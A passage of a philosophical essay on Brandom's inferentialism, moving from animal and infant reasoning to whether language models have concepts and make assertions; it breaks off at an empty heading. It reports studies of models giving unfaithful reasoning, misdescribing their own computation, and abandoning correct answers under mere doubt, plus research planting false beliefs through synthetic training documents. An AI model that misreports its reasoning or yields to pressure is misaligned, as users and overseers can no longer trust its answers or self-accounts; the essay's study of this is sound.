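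Chimpanzees provide a different kind of evidence against the minimal model. When one of two containers held a single piece of food, they acted to keep both within reach while they searched, but only if they hadn't seen where the food went. An animal that treated its guess as a fact would have no reason to keep the second container within reach.

*Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* reports four experiments in which infants who couldn't yet talk worked out by elimination which object was hidden. They used the answer to judge whether a person's action fitted what they already knew of her preferences. In the fourth, they used it to learn a new preference, and then formed expectations about what she would do. Merely avoiding a place or an object can't easily explain this, because the infants used their conclusion about the object as a premise for a conclusion about a person.

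Psychologists still disagree about whether such reasoning uses anything like the word "or". According to *A Continuity in Logical Development*, a toddler might have a logical operator, or might just keep a list of mutually exclusive alternatives and cross some off. Brandom's view doesn't depend on the answer. On his view, good inferences come before logical words, and someone who rules out one location because the food can't be in two places is already sensitive to incompatibility. So the exclusion experiments, taken at face value, are evidence for both abilities that his imagined parrot lacks.

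### Whether belief needs the idea of a mistake

The American philosopher Donald Davidson could have accepted all these results and still denied that the animals believed anything. His argument in "Rational Animals" (1982) runs roughly as follows:

1. A creature that has beliefs must be capable of surprise. A man who thinks he has a coin in his pocket, and finds none, realizes that what he believed was false.
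2. To be surprised in this sense he needs the concept of a belief, and so the idea that a belief can be mistaken.
3. Only creatures that communicate in a language have that idea, because they get it by comparing their own responses to something with another speaker's responses to the same thing.
4. So only creatures with a language have beliefs.

The third step of Davidson's argument is hard to prove, since it says that there is no other way to get the idea of error, but the first two are more doubtful. A chimpanzee that keeps hold of two containers acts as though its guess might be wrong. Davidson can fairly say that it is only keeping its options open, without thinking of its guess *as* a guess. But then it isn't clear why believing that the food is on the left should require thinking about that belief. A man looking for his coin seldom thinks about his own belief about where it is until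 the search fails.

The philosopher Susan Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, agrees with Davidson that acting for a reason requires the possibility of a mistake, but denies that it requires the concept of a mistake. A thermostat can't make a mistake, she thinks, because nothing about it distinguishes missing one target from pursuing another. But an animal can choose the wrong means if it can try several means to one end and its evolutionary history gives its abilities a function. She admits that she has no conclusive argument for this, and adds that crediting an animal with concepts wouldn't help, since Kripke's problem about plus and quus arises even for people, who have concepts.

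Hurley holds that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", within which they act for reasons that they can't use elsewhere. She raises the possibility that a monkey could see that A dominates B and B dominates C, and act on the conclusion that A dominates C, yet be unable to reason the same way about which of three trees has the most fruit. Her evidence about rats is more definite. Rats will press a lever for sugar and will also approach the place where it arrives. If experimenters make the rats associate sugar with nausea, they immediately approach less, but they keep pressing the lever until they encounter the sugar again. Until then, the rat's knowledge that it no longer likes sugar affects only its approach.

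People also have islands of ability that don't carry over to other subjects. Some psychologists claim that we are much better at noticing a broken rule when the breach is cheating, even when the logic is the same. Hurley doesn't conclude that human beings lack concepts, because our use of language shows that we have general abilities that we sometimes fail to exercise. She reserves "conceptual" for abilities that carry over freely from one subject to another, but allows that someone else could say that concepts come in degrees and that animals have rudimentary ones. She thinks the difference is only one of terminology. Kim Sterelny, in *Charting control-space*, has a more basic doubt about whether everyday words such as "reason" and "intention" are suitable for describing how animals control their behaviour at all. If they aren't, we may learn more by finding out what the rat can do than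 by asking whether it has a reason.

Elisabeth Camp asks how much structure an animal's thought could have without being like language. Philosophers call thought *systematic* when its parts recombine, so that anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. Baboons keep track of the rank and family of every member of the troop, and Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth concluded that they think in something like a language, in which thoughts are propositional, open-ended and arranged in hierarchies. In an abstract on the website of the Rutgers Center for Cognitive Science (2009), Camp argues that a system could have all these properties and still fall well short of a language. For example, any baboon can be placed anywhere on a diagram like a family tree, so the diagram can represent that Sylvia outranks Hannah or that Hannah outranks Sylvia, but it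 cannot represent that the figs are ripe.

If Camp is right, the ability to recombine thoughts also comes in degrees. This is consistent with Brandom's claim that nobody can have just one concept, because a baboon's thoughts about rank and family come as a group. But it suggests that such a group can be small and closed off from everything else.

### What Sellars later allowed

Sellars later gave animals more credit than his attack on the thermometer view might suggest. In *Mental events* (Sellars 1981), he distinguished two kinds of "representational system". As James O'Shea summarizes it, "Aristotelian" systems use logical operators or something equivalent, and "Humean" systems do not. An animal with a Humean system can still make primitive inferences, such as expecting thunder when it sees lightning, without having any thought of the form "If there is lightning, there will be thunder."

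Koons and Sachs (2022), in *The Role of Picturing in Sellars's Practical Philosophy*, think that only the environment corrects a Humean inference, whereas other people can correct ours by talking to us. Lifting an empty cup can change Griffin's choice, but telling him that he has overlooked something presumably can't.

They also recall a robot that Sellars had imagined some twenty years earlier. Whenever the robot has recorded several cases of lightning followed by thunder, and none of lightning followed by peace, it prints a sentence saying that thunder always follows lightning. If a later observation contradicts the sentence, the robot's wiring cancels the sentence. The robot therefore goes from some sentences to others and drops one when another conflicts with it, though nobody holds it to what it prints. Sellars's own example thus shows that a sensitivity to consequence and incompatibility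 can exist, in some sense, without any norms between speakers.

### Drawing an inference and answering for it

This challenges Brandom's claim that a response applies a concept only if the responder can use it as both a premise and a conclusion. The infants' conclusion about the hidden object seems to have served as both. If that is enough for applying a concept, the infants were doing so before they could talk.

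Brandom replies that drawing an inference is different from being answerable for it. O'Shea (2018), in *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition*, explains that the inferentialism of Sellars and Brandom is about the rules that govern inference, not the inferences individuals actually draw or are disposed to draw. He quotes Brandom's claim that to use any vocabulary one must "treat some inferences involving it as good and others as bad". A monkey that chooses B over D has made a good choice, but it may not treat choosing D as a bad one.

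This reply is consistent with Brandom's original claim that the parrot's noise lacks a place in the *proprieties* of inference. But "That's red, so it's coloured" was supposed to show what the parrot couldn't do. If some animals can make comparable moves, what they lack is answerability, and Brandom must now rely on his account of norms to show that answerability is necessary for having concepts. Someone who finds that account unconvincing can reasonably accept the experiments as evidence that some animals judge.

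Brandom's reply need not make his claim untestable. He could call anything an animal does a disposition without commitment, but he could say the same of every child, and he doesn't. He accepts behaviour as evidence of commitment in people, so he should also accept it in animals whose behaviour resembles ours in the relevant ways.

The experiments didn't test whether Griffin treats a choice as a mistake. Suppose he watched another parrot choose from the wrong pair of cups, with no reward of his own at stake. If he objected, and objected less when the other bird hadn't seen the empty cup, that would be some evidence that he treated the choice as a mistake. It would also count if he changed his own choice because another bird objected, before any cup had turned out to be empty. When someone gave Alex the wrong item, he would usually say "no" and repeat his request, which looks a little like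 objecting to a mistake. But he wanted the item he had asked for, so his refusal doesn't show that he thought the person had got something wrong.

These tests can check Brandom's claim about animals only if he would accept some results as evidence against it. Suppose parrots corrected one another in this way and accepted correction, over many subjects. If Brandom still said that they were merely disposed to do so, his claim would no longer describe a difference between parrots and people. Griffin's success with the cups doesn't require Brandom to give up the claim, because it is evidence of inference, not of answerability.

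### How a child could cross the line

Every speaker was once an infant, so children somehow move from responding without language to making judgments and assertions. In an essay in *Self, Language, and World*, edited by O'Shea and Rubenstein (2010), O'Shea sets out Sellars's account of how adults help them. Sellars distinguishes rules that say what someone ought to do from rules that say only how things ought to be. A child's responses *ought to be* such that she says "red" to red things, whether or not she knows of any rule. Her parents *ought to do* something to bring this about, and they guide her responses until these are roughly as they should be.

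An imaginary child, Mia, says "red" at eighteen months when she sees an orange bus, and her father says "No, that's orange." Some months later she says "No, orange!" to him when he gets a colour wrong. At three she defends a claim about the bus's colour by saying that it matches her cup, then withdraws the claim when her father holds the cup next to the bus and the colours differ. There is no particular moment in this development when she begins to make judgments.

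Mia's parents will probably have asked her "Why?" long before she could answer. If statuses depend on how people treat one another, as Brandom thinks, treating a child as answerable a little too early may be part of what makes her so. Such treatment isn't enough by itself, because an owner could ask a parrot "Why?" every day for years without making it answerable. Unlike the parrot, Mia gradually starts to answer with reasons and to ask "Why?" herself.

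Brandom can accept much of this and still hold that a person either is or isn't committed to a given claim. A child who moves her knights correctly but keeps forgetting about check is a borderline case of a chess player, though each of her moves is either legal or illegal. Similarly, we might hold Mia to "The bus is orange" well before we hold her to "The shop shuts at six." There could be a sharp line between having and lacking a particular commitment even though no sharp line separates creatures that have commitments from those that don't.

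In "The Emergence of Thought", Davidson observes that we can describe mindless nature and thought but lack a way to describe what comes in between. Hurley's islands are a start on such a description, and they also help answer Fodor and Lepore's complaint that nobody has explained how a child learns a first language without already having beliefs or hypotheses. If infants who can't talk already rule out alternatives and use the result to form new expectations, learning "red" doesn't have to turn a set of bare responses into a system of inferences. The child can attach the word to a small group of inferences she already makes, and her parents can then teach her to take responsibility for them.

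## Whether language models have concepts on the inferential account

Whether a language model trained only on text has the concept *red* depends on whether it makes inferences at all, and on what the inferential account requires besides inference. A child who learns the word "red" can already see red things and reason a little about them. The model has received no visual input, but its training text records a vast amount of what people say about red things and what they conclude from it.

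### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Developers first train it on a huge body of text. At each point the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the word that actually follows, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce this quantity:

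−ln P(next word | the words before it)

Suppose the training text is "The scarf is scarlet, so it's red", and the model gives "red" a probability of 0.2 as the last word. The loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is then about 1.61. If adjusting the model's weights raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.22, though nobody has given the model a rule that scarlet things are red.

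The second stage is tuning on human feedback. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, describe it in three steps. People rank several answers to the same prompt. A second program, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. Then the training procedure adjusts the language model so that its answers earn high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from how it was before. The reward model learns by reducing

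L = −E[ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))]

where x is the prompt, y₁ the preferred answer, y₂ the other answer, r the score, E the average over all the comparisons, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability. If the reward model scores the preferred answer one point higher, it gives a probability of 0.73 to the choice people made, and L is 0.31 for that pair. If it scores the preferred answer one point lower, the probability is 0.27 and L rises to 1.31. Developers also tune models on problems in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer.

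### The parrot in reverse

A text-only model told that a closed box contains a scarlet scarf will say that the scarf is red and isn't green. The trained parrot failed this test. But if someone opens the box, the parrot says "That's red" and the text-only model does nothing, because it has no way to respond to the scarf.

An image classifier is like the parrot. It takes a picture and produces a label, such as "red" or "cow", after training on pictures that people have labelled. It may be more accurate than a person, but it can't do anything with the label, such as infer from "red" that something isn't green.

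Most leading models now process images as well as text. Such a model can label the scarf in a photograph red and list what follows from that, so its behaviour, at least, satisfies both parts of Brandom's two-ply account. A model can also get information through tools. If it queries a thermometer and gets back the text "20 degrees", this looks more like accepting a report than feeling the warmth. Brandom has less reason than most philosophers to care about the difference, since he holds that a physicist can observe mu mesons by looking at trails in a bubble chamber.

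So a lack of contact with the world can't be a reason to deny concepts to language models in general. Such contact also wouldn't ensure that what they say is true. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, points out that a model may refer successfully and still produce false or unstable claims.

### Which inferentialism needs the world

In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom distinguishes three versions of inferentialism, and they have different consequences for a text-only model.

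| Version | What it says about conceptual content | Does "red" require contact with red things? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | A role in inference is necessary | It leaves this open |
| Strong | A role in inference is enough, if the role includes links to perception and action | Yes |
| Hyper | Inferences from sentences to other sentences are enough | No |

Brandom holds strong inferentialism, on which part of the role of "red" is that people may properly say "That's red" when they see something red, without inferring it. Arai and Tsugawa conclude that a text-only model may fit hyper-inferentialism but not strong inferentialism, whereas a model that also processes images could fit the strong version.

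Strong inferentialism requires someone in a practice to have contact with red things, but not everyone. A woman blind from birth can know that blood is red and that nothing is red and green all over, and she can be wrong about the colour of a scarf. She relies on sighted people for reports of colour. A text-only model that exchanges sentences with sighted people might share "red" with them too, much as Brandom shares the concept of tellurium with the metallurgist. But if the only speakers were text-only models, and nobody had ever seen a colour, strong inferentialism would imply that their word "red" was not a colour word.

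Unlike a text-only model, the blind woman can still hear and touch things. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) considers a "pure thinker/talker", a being with no sensory capacities beyond language. With language, it could acquire a much broader class of concepts than by thinking alone. If such a being is possible, lacking the other senses doesn't by itself rule out thought or understanding. The paper doesn't claim that language models are pure thinker/talkers, because that depends on whether they think at all.

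Leighton (2026) argues in *Do LLMs Speak?* that disputes about language models conflate separate dimensions of meaning and agency. Leighton builds on Huw Price's distinction between representing something by having a role in inference and representing it by tracking the environment. A thermostat represents only by tracking, and one might suppose that a text-only model represents only by inferential role.

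Arai and Tsugawa support something like that picture with a thought experiment. They say that if someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would believe that apples are rainbow-coloured. They infer that nothing guarantees a link between the model and the world, since people could alter its text however they liked. But a child would probably believe the same if everyone told her so, and we don't conclude that children's ordinary beliefs are unconnected to apples. Most people who wrote "Apples are red" did so because apples often are. The text therefore depends on the colour of apples, and so does a model trained on it, although by Dretske's strict definition the text doesn't carry the information that apples are red, since people also write falsehoods.

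Text also preserves some of the structure of perception. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou et al., 2021) compares the internal arrangement of colour words in text-trained models with the arrangement of colours in a standard colour space based on human perception. The two arrangements partly matched. The models had learned about colours only from text, a great deal of it written by people who had seen them.

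### Building talk from simpler abilities

Brandom wrote about artificial intelligence well before today's chatbots. In *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), he asks whether an algorithm could build the ability to use language out of abilities that things without language also have. He calls building abilities in this way *algorithmic elaboration*. The book is based on his Locke Lectures, the second of which, *Elaborating Abilities* (2007), treats automata as devices that carry out this elaboration.

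His model case is the word "if". As Toboșaru (2013), in *Brandom’s LX Theory of Logic and the Challenge of Autonomous Vocabularies*, explains, Brandom starts with a system that can already assert "It's scarlet" and "It's red" and can accept or reject the inference from one to the other. The system needs two new connections:

1. Whenever it would accept the inference, it also asserts "If it's scarlet, it's red".
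2. Whenever it asserts "If it's scarlet, it's red", it treats the inference as good, for instance by being disposed to assert "It's red" if it is disposed to assert "It's scarlet".

The system becomes able to use "if" just by linking its existing responses to new stimuli. Brandom calls the capacity to make such changes *response substitution*, and Toboșaru lists two other capacities that the algorithm may use to recombine abilities.

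This shows how to get from inferring to using "if", but it takes inferring for granted. An algorithm that explained language use as a whole would have to start from more basic abilities. *A Defence of AI Functionalism Against Brandom’s Arguments from Holism* states that these must be abilities that non-linguistic things could have, or we would only be explaining language use by language use.

Brandom doubts that anyone can meet this requirement, because of how people update their beliefs. When Dora learns that the ball is green, she has to work out which of her other commitments to revise. With suitable background beliefs, almost any fact can bear on any other, so she can't work from a fixed list. She also has to ignore nearly everything. Fodor illustrated this with the "fridgeon", any particle that exists while his fridge is on. When he switches the fridge on, every particle in the universe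 becomes a fridgeon, and a sensible person pays no attention. There are endless properties like this, and occasionally one matters. Brandom argues that only a language user can pick out such properties, so only a language user can ignore the right ones. If updating is part of using language, and nothing without language can do it, an algorithm can't build language use from non-linguistic abilities.

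He was not hostile to mathematical accounts of language in general. In the 3:AM interview *Between Saying and Doing*, he recalls thinking that people's understanding of one another is not algebraic, but that someone might understand it algebraically. He also distinguished algorithmic elaboration from training, in which a learner moves from one ability to another even though nobody can write out the steps.

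Language models don't fit neatly on either side of that distinction. They acquire their abilities by training, and no programmer writes out how to get from "scarlet" to "red". But every step a trained model takes is arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, which a pocket calculator can do. If a trained model could update its claims as well as a person does, an algorithm would have produced that ability from non-linguistic operations, and Brandom's argument would fail. He could reply that the model isn't really updating, because it has no commitments to update. But then his case would depend entirely on his account of norms, and the argument about fridgeons would add nothing to it.

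### What a model could learn from text alone

Ryan Simonelli argues in "Sapience without Sentience" (2026) that language models could have concepts. He holds that having a concept is mastering the inferential role of an expression, and that training on text is in principle enough for this. If so, a model that has never seen or felt anything could still understand what it says on any subject, which in Brandom's terms would be sapience without sentience.

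The argument works only if text contains everything there is to master about a concept. That seems plausible for "therefore" or "prime number". In the case of "red", a model can learn from text *that* people call blood red on sight, but it can't learn to do so itself. A strong inferentialist who accepts Simonelli's conclusion about "red" has to say that the model relies on other speakers for this part of the word's role, as the blind woman does. That seems reasonable, but it means that the model's concept depends on its belonging to a practice as well as on its training.

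Arai and Tsugawa argue that the way language models work suits inferentialism. Older AI programs had logical operators built in, whereas a language model picks up the inference from "It's an apple" to "It's a fruit" from how people use the words. They see no reason to credit the model with the hidden premise that all apples are fruit, which fits Sellars's view that material inferences come before logic. But this shows only how the model came to make the transition. The improved parrot also went from "red" to "coloured" without a hidden premise, and whether it was inferring anything was still unclear.

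Arai and Tsugawa also use one of Fodor and Lepore's objections against them. Fodor and Lepore complained that inferentialism lets the thought that brown cows are dangerous become part of the meaning of "brown cow", although if brown cows are dangerous, that is because of facts about cows. Arai and Tsugawa reply that a model learns "All bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" by the same process, with no label marking which is true by meaning. This is correct, but it doesn't favour either side. Children also learn both kinds of sentence by hearing them, and Fodor would say that learning two sentences in the same way doesn't make them the same kind of truth. A model may also be able to tell them apart, since its training text includes philosophers discussing the distinction.

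Arai and Tsugawa see several tensions in their own proposal. Brandom's basic unit is the whole proposition, whereas a model processes long lists of continuously varying numbers, and nobody has settled whether parts of that processing correspond to propositions. They also leave open what would justify counting a model as a rational agent. Their case therefore better supports the claim that inferentialism is a useful way to describe models than the claim that models have concepts.

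### Whether raters teach norms

A model that produces good inferences might only be conforming to patterns. Arai and Tsugawa think tuning on feedback supplies the missing norms. They treat a low rating as a sanction in Brandom's sense, and say raters' preferences, together with the reward model based on them, determine what the model ought to say. Within this practice answers are correct or incorrect, even though an outsider can describe all of it as dispositions and physical processes.

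A paper called "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" takes the opposite view. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, defends and extends its argument, which applies Brandom's attack on regularism to language models. According to the argument, people learn a language by having others treat what they say as right or wrong, which involves taking them to have made a commitment and to be answerable for it. Tuning adjusts a model until its outputs have the desired distribution. If there are norms here, Sambrotta says, they are "statistical norms governing token co-occurrence" and not norms of inference. (A token is a word or piece of a word.)

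The word "statistical" fits the first stage of training better than the second. In the first stage, the model's predictions are judged only by which word came next. In the second, raters compare whole answers and may prefer one because its conclusion follows and the other's doesn't. This stage still uses statistics, but that doesn't settle what the model learns. Millikan would look at why a response succeeded. If answers earned high scores because their conclusions followed from their premises, then producing conclusions that follow could be part of what the tuned model's responses are for. Sambrotta also counts Q-LoRA among the methods that introduce correction, but it saves memory during tuning and has no bearing on what the tuning teaches.

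Sambrotta's point about answerability is stronger. When Mia's father said "No, that's orange", he treated her as having claimed that the bus was red. A rater who clicks on the better of two answers need not treat the model as having claimed anything, so the click is more like the seed the trainer gave the parrot.

But if Brandom puts much weight on this difference, he undermines his own account of where norms come from. If Emma's blows could help to create a norm before she had any thoughts about commitments, it is hard to see why a low rating can't. Someone who dismisses the rating as a mere cause has to explain why the blows were more than that. One possible answer is that Emma and John could sanction each other, whereas the ratings in training all go one way. In another training method that Arai and Tsugawa mention, one model rates another's answers and no human need be present, but the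 rating still goes only one way.

Arai and Tsugawa face a different problem. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. The reward model will learn to score the wrong answer higher, and on their account the language model then ought to give the wrong answer. Brandom himself raises this objection against theories on which whatever the community accepts is correct. Arai and Tsugawa could appeal beyond the raters to a wider community whose members go on correcting one another. The ratings would then be only fallible evidence of what the language model ought to say.

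Tuning teaches a model more than which words go together, and it can make the model sensitive to whether an inference is good. But I don't think tuning holds the model to a claim. A user comes closer to doing that later, by saying "But you told me it was scarlet", when the model has to reply.

### Whether words need intentions behind them

Hattiangadi takes a different route to a negative answer. She and Anders Schoubye argue in "The Outputs of Large Language Models Are Meaningless" (2025) that a model's output lacks even literal meaning:

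1. The outputs have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them.
2. Language models can't plausibly have intentions of the right kind.
3. So the outputs have no literal meaning.

They reject the reply that relations among concepts, such as their roles in reasoning, are enough for meaning. They also deny that a model can get its meanings by deferring to human speakers, which is roughly how the blind woman gets "red". They accept that people can learn things from a model's outputs, much as someone behind a screen could learn from the parrot's noise.

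Inferentialists will reject the first premise. Arai and Tsugawa point out that Brandom explains the content of thoughts and intentions by the norms of language, so he can attribute meaning without first establishing intentions. But this reply succeeds only if his explanation of those norms does, and Hattiangadi has also attacked that explanation. Whether the second premise is true depends on what an intention is. By Dennett's test of predictive success, many models have intentions. The argument is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already share the view of the mind it assumes, though it shows how much an inferentialist must defend to conclude that language models have concepts.

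### Consequences that models draw and miss

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that some people attribute the success of language models to human-like capacities and others to shallow pattern matching. They trace the dispute to deeper disagreements about language and cognition. Experiments can't settle those disagreements, but they can show whether a model treats one claim as following from another when it can't have copied the step from its training text. A good test therefore needs a less familiar inference than "That's scarlet, so it's red."

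*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) reports the best-known failure. GPT-4 could answer questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent's name and asked for the celebrity, it was right 33 per cent of the time. Berglund and colleagues also trained models on invented facts, such as that a certain person composed a certain piece of music, and the models could not name the composer when asked about the piece.

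Anyone committed to the claim that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother is also committed to the claim that he is her son, so this failure seems to be strong evidence against models having these concepts. But the same researchers found that models could draw the reverse conclusion when the original statement was in the prompt, so the failure concerned what a model could retrieve from training, not what it would accept. A person who can say the alphabet forwards but not backwards has a similar difficulty.

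Later work has narrowed the problem further. *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning* (Lampinen et al., 2025) compares models given new information in a prompt with models trained on the same information. The models generally drew more kinds of inference from the prompt. But they could also make some reversals after training alone, when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. Results improved when the training data included inferences that a model had written out from the new facts. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie et al., 2025) describes a model trained to fill in missing words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. When given a line of a poem and asked for the line before it, this model did better than GPT-4o. So the failure is due in good part to the direction in which most models learn.

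A related test is whether a model can combine two facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2025), Balesni, Korbak and Evans trained models on invented facts, such as who someone's spouse is and, separately, where the spouse was born. The models did no better than chance when they had to say immediately where the person's spouse was born. They succeeded when they could write out the intermediate step, and they could answer immediately when one of the two facts was an ordinary one from their original training. Ryan Greenblatt (2026) found that more recent models could answer many questions that combined two or even three real facts without writing anything out.

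Models sometimes draw consequences that nobody stated. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris and answer other questions about it accordingly. The effect was unreliable, especially in smaller models. Still, simple association between words explains it poorly, because no sentence in the new training data linked the unnamed city with the name "Paris".

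### Yes to both questions

Brandom's parrot also lacked any sense that "That's red" excludes "That's green". Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested models with pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", which they asked separately. Some models systematically answered "yes" to both or "no" to both, and gave reasonable-looking arguments each time. These are the shares of pairs in which the researchers found this pattern:

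| Model | Pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 0.04% |

The stronger models of the time very rarely contradicted themselves in this way, and developers have since replaced all of these models. Some survey respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, even if they have just agreed with its opposite. On Brandom's account, inconsistency alone doesn't disqualify anyone from having concepts. The finding that a model could argue fluently for either answer is more troubling, because if the model chose its answer before it found the argument, the argument wasn't its reason for the answer.

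*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) found that models were better at defining concepts than at using them. The models correctly defined concepts from literature, game theory and psychology about 94 per cent of the time, but were much less reliable when they had to recognize, write or edit examples. In one case, GPT-4o explained correctly what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then said correctly that the word didn't rhyme. A person who gave that definition would rarely make that mistake. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, describes such patterns of success and failure as unlike those of any naturally intelligent system. A good definition is strong evidence that a person has a concept, because people who can define a concept can usually use it, but it is weaker evidence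 for a model. Similarly, a mistake that would show that a person lacked a concept may only show that a model has an unfamiliar combination of abilities. Hurley's islands of rationality may be a better comparison for models than either a competent speaker or a parrot.

### Carrying a changed fact through

Changing a single fact in a model tests consequence and incompatibility together. It also tests the updating that Brandom thought no algorithm could build from non-linguistic abilities. If a model comes to treat Jack Depp as Johnny Depp's son, it should also treat him as Lily-Rose Depp's brother. Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, checked such consequences for 5,000 changes, using methods that alter a model's parameters to change one fact. The models often gave the new fact when asked for it but failed to change related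 facts to match. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

That result may tell us more about the methods than about the models. Surgery that made a man say "The shop is in Leeds", but left all his other beliefs about the shop alone, would not show that he couldn't reason about shops. Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared such direct edits with a method closer to ordinary learning, which trains a model on many invented documents that all take a false claim for granted. They then asked three things:

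- Does the model use the claim in problems several steps away from it, such as rough numerical estimates?
- Does it keep to the claim when someone challenges it or tells it to check its own answers?
- Does its internal activity resemble its activity for claims that it treated as true all along?

Direct edits did badly. Training on documents often did well on all three, so the false claim behaved much like something the model had learnt normally. But when the false claim contradicted basic knowledge about the world, the model gave it up more easily, and its internal activity for the claim differed from its activity for genuine knowledge.

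A claim that conflicts with much of what a model has learnt is harder to install, as we should expect if the model's claims bear on one another. This also suggests that the rainbow-coloured apples would take more work than Arai and Tsugawa imply, because someone would also have to change the recipes, the paintings and the remarks about blushing cheeks. Even if all this shows only that some strings of words make others less probable, as a sceptic can say, when the effects extend to numerical estimates several steps away they start to resemble what Brandom wanted from someone who grasps a claim. The results show that trained networks can do some of what Brandom said an algorithm couldn't supply, but they don't refute his argument about updating, because they don't show that any model updates as well as a person.

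### What goes on between premise and answer

If a model's answer depends on an intermediate conclusion, researchers may be able to find that conclusion inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The correct completion was "Austin". The prompt didn't name the state, but the researchers found internal activity associated with Texas before the answer appeared. When they replaced this with activity associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento".

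Replacing the activity matters more than finding it, because the replacement shows that the answer depended on the middle step. Someone who held that the model merely associated "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin" wouldn't have predicted "Sacramento". The researchers found a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route, so the model was using something like an inference and something like a memorized association at once. These findings count against the claim that models respond *only* to which words tend to occur together, but they don't bear on whether anyone can hold the model to an answer.

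The same study looked at how the model adds 36 and 59. One internal route estimated the approximate size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This explanation matches how people describe addition in the model's training text, but not what the model did. Brandom's imagined chicken-sexers are also wrong about their own method, yet they still have the concept *male*. To find out what an answer depends on, a tester should therefore change a premise, as the researchers did with Texas, and see whether the conclusion changes, rather than rely on the model's explanation.

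## Whether a language model's output is an assertion

Leo is about to buy a coat from an online shop and asks the shop's chatbot about returns. It replies, "You can return the coat within 60 days for a full refund." The real limit is 30 days. Leo buys the coat and sends it back on day 45, and the shop refuses to refund him.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that the chatbot's sentence means anything. But if we suppose it means what it would mean if a sales assistant had said it, we can ask about its force, that is, whether anyone put the claim forward as true, and if so, who.

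### What an asserter has to be able to do

On Brandom's account, a sales assistant who told Leo about the 60 days would give him permission to rely on the claim and would take on the responsibility of defending it. That suggests five questions about the chatbot:

- Can people challenge it?
- Can it give reasons?
- Can it withdraw a claim?
- Can it keep track of what it has said?
- Does it bear any cost for being wrong?

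The first four look promising. Leo can type "Are you sure?", and the chatbot will reply, usually with something that looks like a reason. If he pastes in the shop's real rule, it will probably apologize and correct itself. It can also refer back to what it said, because its input includes the earlier messages. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, note that people expect anyone who asserts something to defend it, explain it, avoid contradicting it and retract it if it proves unsupported. They think advanced chatbots do all of this impressively, though far from perfectly. From this alone, they conclude only that the case for saying chatbots make assertions is much stronger than it is for a clock or a thermometer.

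Williams and Bayne also point out that chatbots appear to ask questions, give warnings and tell stories. If a chatbot invents a refund rule when answering Leo's question, people call it an error, but nobody minds if it invents one in a short story he requested about a shop. Unlike the parrot, which had only one use for its noise, a chatbot can use the same sentence in a story and in an answer, and respond differently to objections in each case.

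### Withdrawing the right claims

A chatbot that withdraws claims when people object isn't necessarily responding to their objections. It should withdraw its false claims more often than its true ones. So two rates matter, as they did for the parrot and red things:

P(it withdraws the answer | the answer was wrong)

P(it withdraws the answer | the answer was right)

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and is asked "Are you sure?" after each one. If it switches half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, it loses 40 right answers, corrects 10 wrong ones, and ends up with 50 right. If it switches only 2 of the 80 right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones, it ends up with 93 right.

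Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, challenged ten language models in this way on seven classification tasks. The models changed their answers 46 per cent of the time on average, and every model became less accurate, by an average of 17 per cent. Developers have since replaced those models. Fanous and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, disputed answers from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to questions in mathematics and medicine. The models changed a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5 per cent of cases, and a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7 per cent. They were most likely to give up a right answer when the objection included a citation.

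The last finding is not very damaging, because people also give up true claims when someone cites a source against them. The changes after "Are you sure?" are more damaging, because the question gives no reason to think that the answer is false. A sales assistant who hears it should give her reason, and needs to withdraw the claim only if she has none. Leo learns very little from the chatbot's apology if it would drop the true rule as readily as the false one when he sounds doubtful.

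### Giving reasons and overstating them

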